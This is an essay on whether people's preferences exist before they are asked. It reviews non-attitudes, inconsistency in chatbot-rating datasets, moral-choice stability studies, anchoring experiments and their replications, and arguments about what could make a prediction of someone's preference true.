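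### Answers with no opinion behind them

Some people may answer without having or forming a view. The political scientist Philip Converse described such answers in 1964, and researchers call them *non-attitudes*. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise his work, people's answers to the same political question months apart were only weakly related on several issues, and many people seemed to have no opinion to report. Later research suggests that people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey offers "I don't know" as an option, the distribution of answers changes sharply.

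A non-attitude differs from a constructed preference. Someone who has never compared cleaner air with a better computer can think about them when asked, and her answer will reflect things she cares about. Another person may pick an answer at random to get to the end of the survey. The possibilities predict different patterns when researchers repeat a question or change the procedure:

| What lies behind the answers | Same question again | Different procedure |
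|---|---|---|
| Stable preference, symmetric noise | Answers vary but favour one option | They favour the same option |
| Stable preference, biased procedure | Answers vary but favour one option | They may favour the other option |
| Constructed preference | Answers favour one option if the same considerations come to mind | They may favour the other option |
| Non-attitude | Answers favour neither option | They favour neither option |

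The second and third rows are nearly identical, which is why the argument over noisy coding is hard to settle with this kind of evidence. The last row looks easier to identify, but weak preferences blur it. If a person picks one option with probability *p* each time, the chance that she gives the same answer twice is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If a person's answers are independent, the chance that they answer the same question the same way twice is 0.82 for someone with a strong preference, who picks one option 90% of the time. It is 0.52 for someone who picks one option 60% of the time, and 0.50 for someone who answers at random. Telling the last two people apart by how often their answers match would take thousands of repeated questions.

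### Four kinds of rating

The distinction has practical consequences for companies that train chatbots on human ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues sort these ratings into four types:

- a non-attitude, which carries no information about what the annotator values
- a constructed preference, which carries some information but depends on what was salient at the time
- a measurement artefact, where the annotator misread the task or misused the scale
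- a genuine preference, which may still be only partly formed

They propose four checks to tell these apart. An annotator should give similar ratings when she sees the same item later, when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and when the replies appear in a different order. She should also take a consistent position across items that involve the same value. None of these checks would detect that one annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" while another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", because each would be consistent in rating a different thing.

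The researchers applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for identical replies to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes included one annotator's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello". Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

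The researchers assigned these labels largely by judging the content. They decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, so they classed every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar pleasantry as a non-attitude. The ratings themselves hardly distinguish the two main types, with an average gap of 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. Because the researchers selected only cases with a large gap, the proportions don't show how common each type is among ratings in general.

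The wording check used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One researcher judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In 71% of cases an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The percentages are only a rough guide because there were so few pairs and only one person judged whether the prompts were equivalent.

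PluriHarms also reports that the majority verdict on harm flips for 18.6% of prompts, but this finding uses a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything that annotator had rated. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall. The researchers then compared the majority verdicts of small samples of annotators with and without those who had high ratios. An appendix counts 17 prompts whose verdict changed when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it does not show how the 18.6% follows from these counts.

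This measure can count careful judgement as inconsistency. A theme may include both a worried parent's question about self-harm and a request for methods. If an annotator rates the first 5 and the second 95, her ratings will vary widely within the theme, even if she would give the same scores next week. Someone who rates anything that mentions self-harm at 90 will look consistent. This might help explain why the less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, since people who look at the details will find some prompts harmless. The flipped verdicts therefore don't show that the excluded annotators lacked preferences.

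Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the random-utility view suits some ratings. If an annotator picks one reply over another in 75% of contexts, they are willing to call that a weak preference and train a model on it. But they object that a model of random noise treats answers given without an opinion, and answers that follow the wording, as imprecise readings of a preference.

### The same patients, over and over

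The most direct way to measure noise is to repeat a question, and two studies have done so for a serious moral choice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many years of life they would gain and how many dependants they had. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions came up in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the questions harder to recognise.

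The researchers analysed answers from 52 people in the larger of the study's two experiments. When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, participants gave their own usual answer over 99% of the time. On three questions that divided people, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Each repeated question appeared twice per session, so a person who completed all ten sessions answered it twenty times. Someone who tossed a coin each time would give their usual answer about 59% of the time, because one side usually comes up more than the other. Most participants therefore had a real leaning even on the three divisive questions, although a few were close to an even split.

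Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one question. A window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

The researchers used each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then calculated a score for every patient. People changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). The random-utility view predicts this, since a small disturbance can reverse a choice only when the scores are close.

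Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and most often when each patient had several points in their favour. People who considered more features also changed their answers more often. They conclude that the instability is not just random noise, because it is related to how difficult people find the decision. But random noise would also produce that relationship, because it changes people's answers more often when the options are close.

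The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for new pairs of patients. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. This suggests that people changed how they decide, because noise alone should produce about as much disagreement after one day as after ten. The trend was weak, with a correlation of −0.12, and some of the disagreement between sessions comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues had checked for this by simulating participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly. Models fitted to different sessions of these simulated participants agreed 89% of the time, compared with 80% for real people.

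Keswani and colleagues also found that people changed in different ways. Some relied increasingly on the one feature that mattered most to them. Others kept weighing many features similarly but still changed their answers to repeated questions, and a third group kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. For people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, the error rate of a predictor trained on their own earlier choices was 16 percentage points higher than for people who were stable in both respects. In three out of four comparisons, its error rate for this unstable group also rose with the age of the training data.

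Participants in both studies chose between two patients and never rated them one at a time, so the results show how steady a preference is under one procedure but not whether it would survive another. The results also don't show why some people narrowed their attention to a single feature. They may have grown tired of weighing eight features and taken a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are the better record of what they think. Or they may have worked out over several sessions what they cared about most, in which case their later answers are the better record. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices look the same either way, and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

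## How much is fixed before anyone asks

A person who gives the same answer every time she is asked may have had the preference all along, or she may have made up her first answer and kept to it. Researchers usually take steady answers as a sign that the preference was already there. If she made up her first answer, the regularity is still real, but it began when she was first asked.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argued that a person's first valuation is often arbitrary but her later ones are consistent with it. The opposing view is that people have preferences before anyone asks, but unfamiliar or contrived questions fail to bring them out.

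### Prices from social security numbers

Ariely and colleagues borrowed a technique from research on factual estimates. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than a number from a wheel of fortune, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when that number was 10 and 45% when it was 65. Psychologists call such a number an *anchor*.

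Ariely and colleagues tested whether anchors also affect what people are willing to pay. They showed 55 MBA students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) six products, with an average shop price of about $70, without mentioning the prices. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price, said whether she would buy each product for that amount, and then stated the most she would pay for it. A random device decided which of the two answers would count, and the rules of sale rewarded honest prices, as in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with real money.

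Students with higher numbers were willing to pay more for every product. The averages for the lowest and highest fifths of the class were:

| Product | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

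Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. They seemed to know which of two similar products was better without knowing what either was worth to them.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and her social security number ends in 25. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so they don't determine whether she would pay it for either wine. If she agrees, for whatever reason, to buy the average wine at $25, she sets a precedent. The rare wine must now be worth more than $25 to her, because it is better. When she then names her highest prices, both will be above $25 and the rare wine's will be higher.

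An economist who saw only her later answers would find nothing wrong with them. She pays more for better wine, and if she remembers her earlier choices and avoids contradicting them, she will never violate transitivity. Ariely and colleagues call this an "illusion of order". They also cite the economist Gary Becker's 1962 point that even shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would, on the whole, buy less of a product when its price rose. Orderly demand is therefore weak evidence that people had values in mind before they went shopping.

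### Prices for an unpleasant noise

The students might have been unsure what wine and keyboards cost in shops, so Ariely and colleagues tested something that has no shop price and that people could sample in full before valuing it. They played a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds to 132 people at MIT, mostly students. They asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked another the same question with 50 cents, and asked a third group neither question.

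Over nine trials, everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. A computer again drew random prices to reward honest answers. All participants saw the same chart of possible prices, so the groups had the same information about likely payments.

The 50-cent group asked for 59.6 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 39.8 cents and the group without an anchor for 43.9 cents. People in all three groups had heard the same noise and knew how unpleasant they found it. They apparently didn't know how much money that unpleasantness was worth to them, and a passing mention of 50 cents raised the price they settled on. Once they had a price, they adjusted it sensibly for sounds of different lengths. Across their six experiments, Ariely and colleagues report that experience with the noise did not reduce the effect and that market bidding did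 not necessarily reduce it either.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, although they had tried a sample of it. If that is right, there would be no fact in such cases about whether the person should pay for the experience or be paid, let alone how much.

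### What survives replication

Other researchers have had mixed results reproducing these large effects. In Sweden, Bergman and colleagues found a clear effect for five of six products. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the shopping experiment with 78 American undergraduates, who got their anchors from a computer's random number generator, and found no significant effect for any product. They also found no significant effect when people named selling prices. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with unpleasant sounds. The high-anchor group asked for 29% more than the low-anchor group, compared with 50% more in the original, and with 116 people the difference could easily have been chance.

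In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) tried to find out why the shopping experiments disagreed. Fudenberg and his colleagues had recruited people by email for a laboratory study, while Ariely and his colleagues had presented theirs as a class exercise. The source of the anchor also differed, and in one earlier experiment that used social security numbers as anchors, 34% of participants said they thought the numbers carried information.

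Yoon and colleagues tested 116 students, either in class or in a laboratory, using either their social security numbers or a draw from a hundred numbered cards as the anchor. Each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average valuation by 19 cents overall, and by 21 cents among the students who drew cards. Neither the setting nor the source of the anchor made a detectable difference. In a second experiment, with 82 students, it also made no detectable difference whether the cover story was a lesson in measuring demand or an academic experiment.

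The effects were real but much smaller than the original ones. For the four products that closely matched those in the earlier studies, students whose anchors were in the highest fifth offered 1.3 to 1.8 times as much as those whose anchors were in the lowest fifth. The ratios were 2.2 to 3.5 in the experiment by Ariely and colleagues and 0.8 to 0.9 in the one by Fudenberg and colleagues.

A larger experiment in Amsterdam made it especially clear to participants that the anchor was random. Each of 316 people, most of them economics students, rolled a ten-sided die twice in front of the experimenter to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price and then named the lowest price they would accept. People with anchors in the upper half asked for €6.07 on average and those with anchors in the lower half asked for €5.79, a difference that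 could easily be due to chance. This null result is hard to dismiss because the sample was large enough that a moderate effect would almost certainly have been detected, and the anchors covered the range in which most people's valuations fell.

The researchers in Amsterdam also compared 19 studies that used real goods or payments. The anchor had a sizeable effect when people might have taken it as a hint, but no effect when they could see it was random. The researchers concluded that an arbitrary number influences valuations only when people mistake it for information. That would make the original result less puzzling, since a shopper who takes $80 as a clue to a keyboard's market price has a sensible reason to offer more.

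This conclusion depends on how one classifies the anchors. The only clearly random anchors in the comparison came from the Amsterdam experiment and from Fudenberg and colleagues. The researchers classed the experiments by Yoon and colleagues as questionable because the instructions did not rule out a link between the random number and the product's price. But a student who has just drawn a card from a numbered deck has little reason to suspect such a link.

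Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, classify anchors differently, counting social security numbers as explicitly random. They combined 53 studies from 24 articles and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the valuation, smaller than the 0.32 to 0.52 in the original shopping experiment. The average was 0.42 when the anchor had some relevance to the product, such as a price someone else had supposedly paid, and 0.21 when it was random. Results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, and more recent studies tended to find smaller effects. A statistical test found no significant evidence that unpublished studies were missing, although small studies with small effects seemed scarce.

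The most recent synthesis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 effect sizes from anchoring of every kind, including factual estimates. On average, high and low anchors moved judgements apart by 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect remained large after corrections for extensive publication bias. But it appeared weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had incentives to answer well. The role of incentives is uncertain, because they made no difference in a pre-registered study of 1,968 people that accompanied an earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, and Li and his co-authors found no clear effect on valuations.

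The threefold differences from the MIT classroom therefore look exceptional. Anchors that seem relevant reliably change what people will pay. Random anchors have a modest effect on average, and may have none when everyone can see where they came from. A correlation of 0.21 means the anchor accounts for about 4% of the variation in valuations. Some of the other 96% is noise, but much of it could reflect tastes, incomes and knowledge that people had before the experiment.

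### When an arbitrary answer lasts

Even a modest effect would matter if it changed what the person wants. A random number might only distort her answer for a few minutes, or it might change how she values the product from then on.

In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, Yoon and Fong had 150 students decide whether to buy six products, including a cordless mouse, an art book and dinner at a restaurant, at a random price. The students then valued the products. Each extra dollar in the random price raised their valuations by 24 cents in the first session and by about 12 cents in the last, four or eight weeks later. Nearly all of the decline happened in the first week. Only 41 students could correctly recall their random price at the end, and the effect was no stronger among them.

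The students might have remembered the valuations they had stated and repeated them to appear consistent. To check this, Yoon and Fong ran an online experiment with 628 participants. Half of them only accepted or rejected the random prices in the first session and stated no valuation until a week later. The anchor then affected them about as much as it affected people who had stated valuations at the start, so a single yes or no was apparently enough for the effect to last.

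A third experiment, with 362 people, included some who never saw a random price. This made it possible to see which anchors lasted. The table shows how far average valuations were from those of people without an anchor. Low and high anchors are those that fell in the bottom or top quarter of what people without an anchor would pay:

| Random price | Same session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $18.47 lower | $13.30 lower |
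| Middle | $6.50 lower | $6.95 lower |
| High | $5.27 higher | $0.31 lower |

The effect of high anchors disappeared within a week, but most of the effect of low ones remained. People who had seen a low price also changed their valuations by about $4 less per product between sessions than people who had seen no price, even though a random number had influenced their answers. A researcher who used stability as a test for pre-existing preferences would therefore have found stronger evidence of them in the people who had seen a low price than in those who had seen none.

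It is less clear what the anchor changed. Someone who turns down a kettle at $12 might like it less afterward, or she might come to believe that kettles are cheap, which would affect what she is willing to pay. Either way, she now has a valuation she did not have before, and an algorithm that learned it could forecast her answer next month. The forecast would be right about a fact that the first question helped create. A prediction shown to her before she answered might also help create her valuation.

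### Learning what matters by choosing

*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes a more ordinary way to acquire a preference than anchoring, with the example of a man who is about to become a father and needs a pushchair. A heavy one might be more stable and a light one easier to steer, and he does not know whether stability or steering matters more. A mother who has already owned a heavy pushchair is certain she wants a light one and looks only at those. Hoeffler and Ariely think the constructive view describes the new parent well and the economist's view describes the experienced one.

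They tested this on 84 students with another set of annoying sounds, which differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned the listener towards payment. The students started in one of four groups. The first only read descriptions of the sounds, and the second also heard them. The third made easy choices between sounds that were equally loud and long but earned different numbers of points. The fourth made hard choices, such as between a quieter sound and one that earned more points. All the students then made the same 45 choices between pairs of new sounds, hearing the one they picked each time, and finally rated the sounds by dividing 100 points among them.

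Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a student had chosen a sound that she later rated below the alternative. In the group that had begun by hearing sounds without choosing, 35% of the early choices and 21% of the last ones contradicted the later ratings. The rate also fell reliably in the groups that had begun with descriptions or easy choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices settle preferences fastest, although the total number of contradictions did not differ reliably between the groups they compared. Students also rated the sounds at the end, soon after their last choices, so preferences that kept drifting would also have seemed to settle.

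Students' confidence was a poor guide to their consistency. Those who began with easy choices were the surest of what they wanted, and those who began with hard ones were the least sure. The first group may have learned from the easy choices that deciding between sounds was simple, but not how much loudness they would put up with for an extra point.

In a second study, 182 students considered pairs of microwaves, computers, bicycles and other products. Half chose one from each pair and half only read about them. Those who chose gave narrower ranges for how much each feature mattered, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The ranges were also estimates of what would matter to the average student, so they are weak evidence about the students' own tastes. A third study asked people about their own preferences, and repeated choices again made those preferences more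 stable.

### Discovered or made

The *discovered preference hypothesis* offers a very different explanation of why preferences settle with practice. Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to get rid of preference reversals, proposed it in 1996. He argued that people have consistent preferences but don't fully know them at first, so they answer impulsively in an unfamiliar task. With practice, feedback and something at stake, they work out what they want, and their choices begin to reflect the ranking they had from the start. At a later stage, they also learn to take account of how other people will behave.

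Discovery and construction both predict that answers will become more consistent as people practice, but only construction allows the final answer to depend on where a person started. Suppose two people have identical tastes, but one first considers a price of $10 for a keyboard and the other a price of $60. If they are discovering that the keyboard is worth $35 to them, practice should bring both to $35. If they are constructing a value, the first may settle at $25 and the second at $45, and each will answer consistently from then on.

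The evidence on anchors gives some support to each view. In Yoon and Fong's third experiment, the valuations of people who had seen high prices returned within a week to the level of those who had seen none, as Plott would expect, but the valuations of people who had seen low prices did not. In the experiment with unpleasant sounds, the groups did not converge over nine trials with the same noise.

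A defender of the discovery hypothesis can reply that nine trials are not many, or that a few cents give people little reason to think hard. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis hard to refute, because whenever people with different starting points fail to converge, someone can say they needed more practice. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to specify in advance how much experience is enough.

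Markets were supposed to provide the right kind of experience. After naming their selling prices, the people in Amsterdam traded wine in groups of two or eight, where they could see one another's bids, and then valued the bottle again. The average distance between their valuations and their group's original average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. In the larger groups, people's earlier valuations also had less influence on their later ones.

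The idea that people discover their preferences does not readily explain this. If each person were finding out what the wine was worth to her, she would have no reason to move towards the valuations of the people she happened to trade with. She might, however, have reasonably treated their bids as evidence about the wine's quality or its price in the shops.

### The medium pillow

The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson offered a different defence of pre-existing preferences in a 2008 article called *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* A shopper choosing between a soft, a medium and a firm pillow may well take the medium one because it is a safe compromise. If the shop had stocked a different range, another pillow would have been in the middle and she might have taken that, so her choice is constructed. But whether she finds the pillow comfortable to sleep on at home will have little to do with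 the shop's selection.

Simonson's explanation is that people have *inherent preferences*, dispositions to like or want certain things that exist before anyone asks and do not depend on the context of the question. These dispositions can be dormant. Someone may be disposed to enjoy a food she has never tasted, without knowing it yet. Inherent preferences are therefore an attractive target for a predictor, which might identify the right pillow before the shopper has tried it.

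He also argued that researchers had exaggerated how common constructed preferences are by designing experiments to produce them. They picked options that were close in value, made the trade-offs difficult and used products that people had no strong feelings about. Their methods give this argument some support. Lichtenstein and Slovic looked for pairs of bets that people would find hard to rank. Hoeffler and Ariely say that they used noises to exclude any effect of prior knowledge. Ariely and colleagues chose noises partly because they have no market price for people to refer to.

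Experimenters can reasonably choose conditions in which preferences are likely to be constructed, just as a chemist studying a reaction picks conditions in which it will occur. The results show that construction can happen, but they are weak evidence of how much of everyday choice works that way. This criticism applies less to the study of MBA students, who valued familiar goods such as chocolates, wine and computer accessories, though the effect of random numbers on such goods has since turned out to be smaller than first reported.

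Bettman, Luce and Payne, three of the researchers who had developed the constructive view, replied in *Preference Construction and Preference Stability*. They accepted that preferences can be stable but argued that a stable preference need not be inherent, because a person who has constructed a preference once can draw on it the next time. They thought it more useful to ask what makes preferences stable than to look for preferences that context has not shaped.

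An anchor's influence can last for eight weeks. Yoon and Fong think this fits the reply by Bettman, Luce and Payne better than Simonson's view that the influence is a short-term distortion of the answer, because an old anchor seems to feed into new valuations. This argument works for prices but not for the pillow example, because no anchoring experiment shows that a random number can make a pillow comfortable.

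In another commentary, *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift argued that researchers should combine the two views and treat a choice as the joint result of lasting tastes and context. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a woman's lasting liking is 3 for the soft pillow, 5 for the medium and 6 for the firm, and that being the middle option adds 2. When the shop offers all three, the medium pillow scores 7 and she buys it. When it offers only medium and firm, neither is in the middle, so she buys the firm one, which scores 6 to the medium's 5. At home the bonus for being in the middle no longer applies, so she would be happier with the firm pillow whatever the shop had offered.

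On this model there is a fact about which pillow suits her, and she picks the wrong one when she chooses from the full range. But the model assumes that researchers can separate the lasting part from the contextual part. That is easiest when they can observe something besides choices, such as how well she sleeps.

### Wine against wine, and wine against money

Preferences tend to be more stable for familiar things, as Hoeffler and Ariely suggested. Among the studies compared in Amsterdam that used anchors people could take as a hint, the anchors had more influence on how people valued unfamiliar things, such as noises and nasty drinks, than on how they valued ordinary goods. But anchors can affect familiar goods too. In a third experiment, Yoon and colleagues asked some of their students to recall what they had paid for similar products before showing them random prices, and the random prices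 still affected what the students were willing to pay.

The type of comparison seems to matter more. Nearly everyone in the MIT classroom preferred the rare wine to the average one, and anyone listening to a scream would rather it lasted ten seconds than sixty. In such cases the options differ on only one feature, so people don't have to weigh one feature against another. The original experiment could not show whether rankings between different kinds of product are equally stable, because each student used the same number as an anchor for all six products, and an anchor that raises every price leaves their order mostly unchanged.

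Yoon and Fong's online experiment gives a better idea, because half of the participants saw a different random price for each product. On average, each dollar in the price added about 31 cents to an immediate valuation. Someone who saw $10 for a kettle and $90 for a speaker would therefore value the speaker about $25 higher, relative to the kettle, than if the two prices had been equal. That difference is as large as the gap in shop price between the cheapest and most expensive of the six products. A week later it would still be around $10. If someone otherwise valued the two products about equally, the random prices could determine which one they preferred.

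Features can also be hard to judge alone but easy to compare. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who saw only one candidate rated the first more favourably, while those who saw both preferred the second. Everyone presumably thought 5,000 jobs were better than 1,000. But without a comparison they had little idea how good either number was, whereas they knew what to think of drunk driving.

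The strongest part of Simonson's case is that trying a thing helps people know whether they like it. In Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment, students who had only read about the sounds took longer to choose between them than students who had heard them. But trying a thing does not tell people what it is worth. It didn't for the people at MIT, who had all just listened to the scream when they priced it. A woman who wakes up with a stiff neck has learned that the medium pillow is wrong for her, but she may still have no settled idea of what she would pay for a better one.

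## What could make a prediction of someone's preference true

A predictor could have been right that the medium pillow would not suit the shopper, but if she had no settled price for a better one, there may have been no price for it to get right. The no-fact argument turns this doubt into a general claim:

1. A person prefers A to B before anyone asks only if something about her already settles the ranking.
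2. For many pairs of options, nothing does.
3. A predictor can be right only about something settled beforehand.

So for those pairs, no predictor can know the person's preference better than she does, because there is no preference for either of them to know.

Suppose an engineer has two job offers. Job A is more interesting, and job B pays $5,000 a year more. Suppose also that we could ask her about them repeatedly without her remembering or getting tired. When she chooses between the offers, she picks A with probability 0.70. When she names the smallest sum she would take to give up each offer, she names the larger sum for A with probability 0.35, perhaps because a question about money makes her think about salary. One rate is above one half and the other is below it, so a stable preference with symmetric noise could not produce both.

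### Testing the premises

The first premise is close to a definition, but its plausibility depends on what "something about her" includes. The phrase has to cover more than a ranking she has already worked out. A sugar lump is soluble before anyone drops it in tea, and it doesn't need to contain a record of its solubility. Similarly, what the engineer enjoys, remembers and owes on her mortgage might dispose her to pick job A before she has compared the two jobs. If dispositions count, the premise is hard to deny. But dispositions depend on conditions. Sugar dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, and the engineer tends to favour A when she chooses between the jobs and B when she puts a price on each.

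The evidence for the second premise comes from preference reversals and from the random numbers that changed what people would pay. In *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, Hill (2008) argues that people often have no complete and stable ordering of what they want, and that it is rational not to have one. People may even notice that their ordering is incomplete. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) mention a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to treat two options as incomparable for a person if she would pay a small amount to postpone the decision. Someone who was merely indifferent could toss a coin and keep her money. The test isn't perfect, because a person who expected to learn more by waiting might also pay.

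This evidence does not quite establish the premise. It shows that, for many pairs, no single ranking fits all of a person's answers. But if one way of asking had authority over the others, the answer it produced could settle the ranking even when the others disagreed. The engineer would prefer A if choosing had that authority and B if pricing did. The second premise is true of her only if neither method has it.

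The third premise is false as it stands. A prediction that a football match will end 2–1 is true if it does, even if nothing had settled the score at kick-off. Similarly, a prediction that the engineer will choose A is true if she does, whatever was true of her the day before.

That predictor *forecasts* an answer, which is different from *detecting* a preference. If the engineer picks job B, a forecast that she would pick A was wrong. But someone who claims to have detected a preference for A can say that she picked the wrong job. That can be true only if there is a fact about what she prefers apart from the answer she gave. The third premise therefore holds for detection, and the no-fact argument still applies to detection but not to forecasting.

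The video someone is most likely to finish may not be the one she would enjoy most. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated programs that pick a video for each user every day. Each simulated user had five numbers for what she enjoyed in a video and five for how easily tricks such as cliffhangers kept her watching. When a program that knew all ten numbers picked the video the user was most likely to finish, she finished it about 77% of the time, compared with about 46% when a program picked the video she would enjoy most. Gorman and Armstrong could separate enjoyment from susceptibility to tricks because they had written both into the model. Real people have no such numbers written into them, so a claim to have detected a real preference needs some other fact to make it true.

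### A ranking she already has

The simplest candidate is a *stored ranking* that the engineer formed earlier and still holds. If she decided last month that she would rather have job A, that decision makes a prediction of A true, and answering B would be a mistake. A lifelong coffee drinker plausibly has a ranking like this.

The engineer's answers don't show whether she has a stored ranking, or which one. Gorman and Armstrong report a proof that no one can work out an irrational person's preferences from her behaviour alone. Behaviour depends on preferences and irrationalities together, and different combinations can produce exactly the same behaviour. For instance, the engineer may rank A above B and tend to overrate salary when she thinks about prices, or she may rank B above A and tend to choose whichever job is easier to justify to other people. Either combination could produce rates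 of 0.70 and 0.35, and so could having no stored ranking. Asking her another thousand times would measure the two rates more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

The same difficulty arises in an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Some students were given a mug and asked whether they would sell it at various prices. Others chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers, although both groups could end up with either a mug or money. It is hard to think of a good reason for valuing a mug twice as highly in one case, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

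An algorithm can't infer preferences from behaviour without what Gorman and Armstrong call normative assumptions. One of their examples is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. People make assumptions like the first so readily that programmers may build them in without noticing.

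Their result limits what behaviour can show, but it doesn't rule out a stored ranking. The engineer might remember making up her mind, or have told a friend. But if both offers arrived this morning, she has had little time to rank them. She may form a ranking at the moment she chooses, but Hill points out that such a ranking belongs to that context and will almost certainly change. Hill adds that if people have rankings only at the moment of choice, the theory that they choose what they rank highest is almost a tautology.

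### What she would answer to one question

A *procedure-relative preference* is the answer a person would give, or the probability that they would give it, under one named elicitation procedure. The engineer has at least two such preferences, since she favours A with probability 0.70 when choosing and 0.35 when pricing. Her dispositions make both statements true, and can do so before anyone asks her. The statements don't contradict each other, just as a sugar lump can be soluble in water and insoluble in oil.

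Some researchers restrict the word "preference" to one procedure. Cailloux and Destercke give the example of Luce, who studies preferences as people express them in choices and leaves judgements aside. That restriction makes it easier to defend the assumption that preferences are complete. Cailloux and Destercke doubt that the restriction suits recommender systems, where it may be hard to impose or may lead to behaviour that users don't want.

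Even "choosing" covers more than one procedure. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The engineer's 0.70 might likewise be an average of 0.80 in the morning and 0.60 in the evening. We could include the time of day in the procedure, then her mood, the order of the offers and the interviewer's tone of voice. Eventually the description would fit only one occasion, and the procedure-relative preference would be little more than the answer she gave then.

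A prediction about a procedure-relative preference can also be true without telling people what they want to know. If the engineer asks a friend which job she really wants, it won't help her to hear that she wants A when she chooses and B when she names prices. But sometimes the purpose of the prediction determines which procedure to use. An employer who wants to know whether she will accept an offer needs the probability based on choosing, because she will have to accept one offer and decline the other. An employer working out the cost of buying her out of a contract might need the probability based on pricing. These are good reasons to use a particular procedure, but they don't show that it reveals what she really prefers.

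### A share of all her answers

One way to get a single verdict is to average across procedures. If choosing and pricing count equally, the engineer favours A in 52.5% of her answers. If pricing gets 80% of the weight, she favours A in only 42%:

*equal weights:* 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.525

*80% on pricing:* 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.42

Job A comes out ahead only if choosing has more than three-sevenths of the weight. Both calculations use her same dispositions and differ only in the weights.

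Equal weights look neutral, but they depend on how we count the procedures. A researcher might treat selling prices and buying prices as two procedures, or treat choosing with A listed first and choosing with B listed first as two. Suppose that these variations make no difference to the engineer, so that she favours A 70% of the time in every kind of choice and 35% of the time with every kind of price. Splitting a procedure in two can still reverse the verdict:

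| Procedures, each with equal weight | Share of answers that favour A | Job ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing; pricing | 52.5% | A |
| Choosing; selling price; buying price | 46.7% | B |
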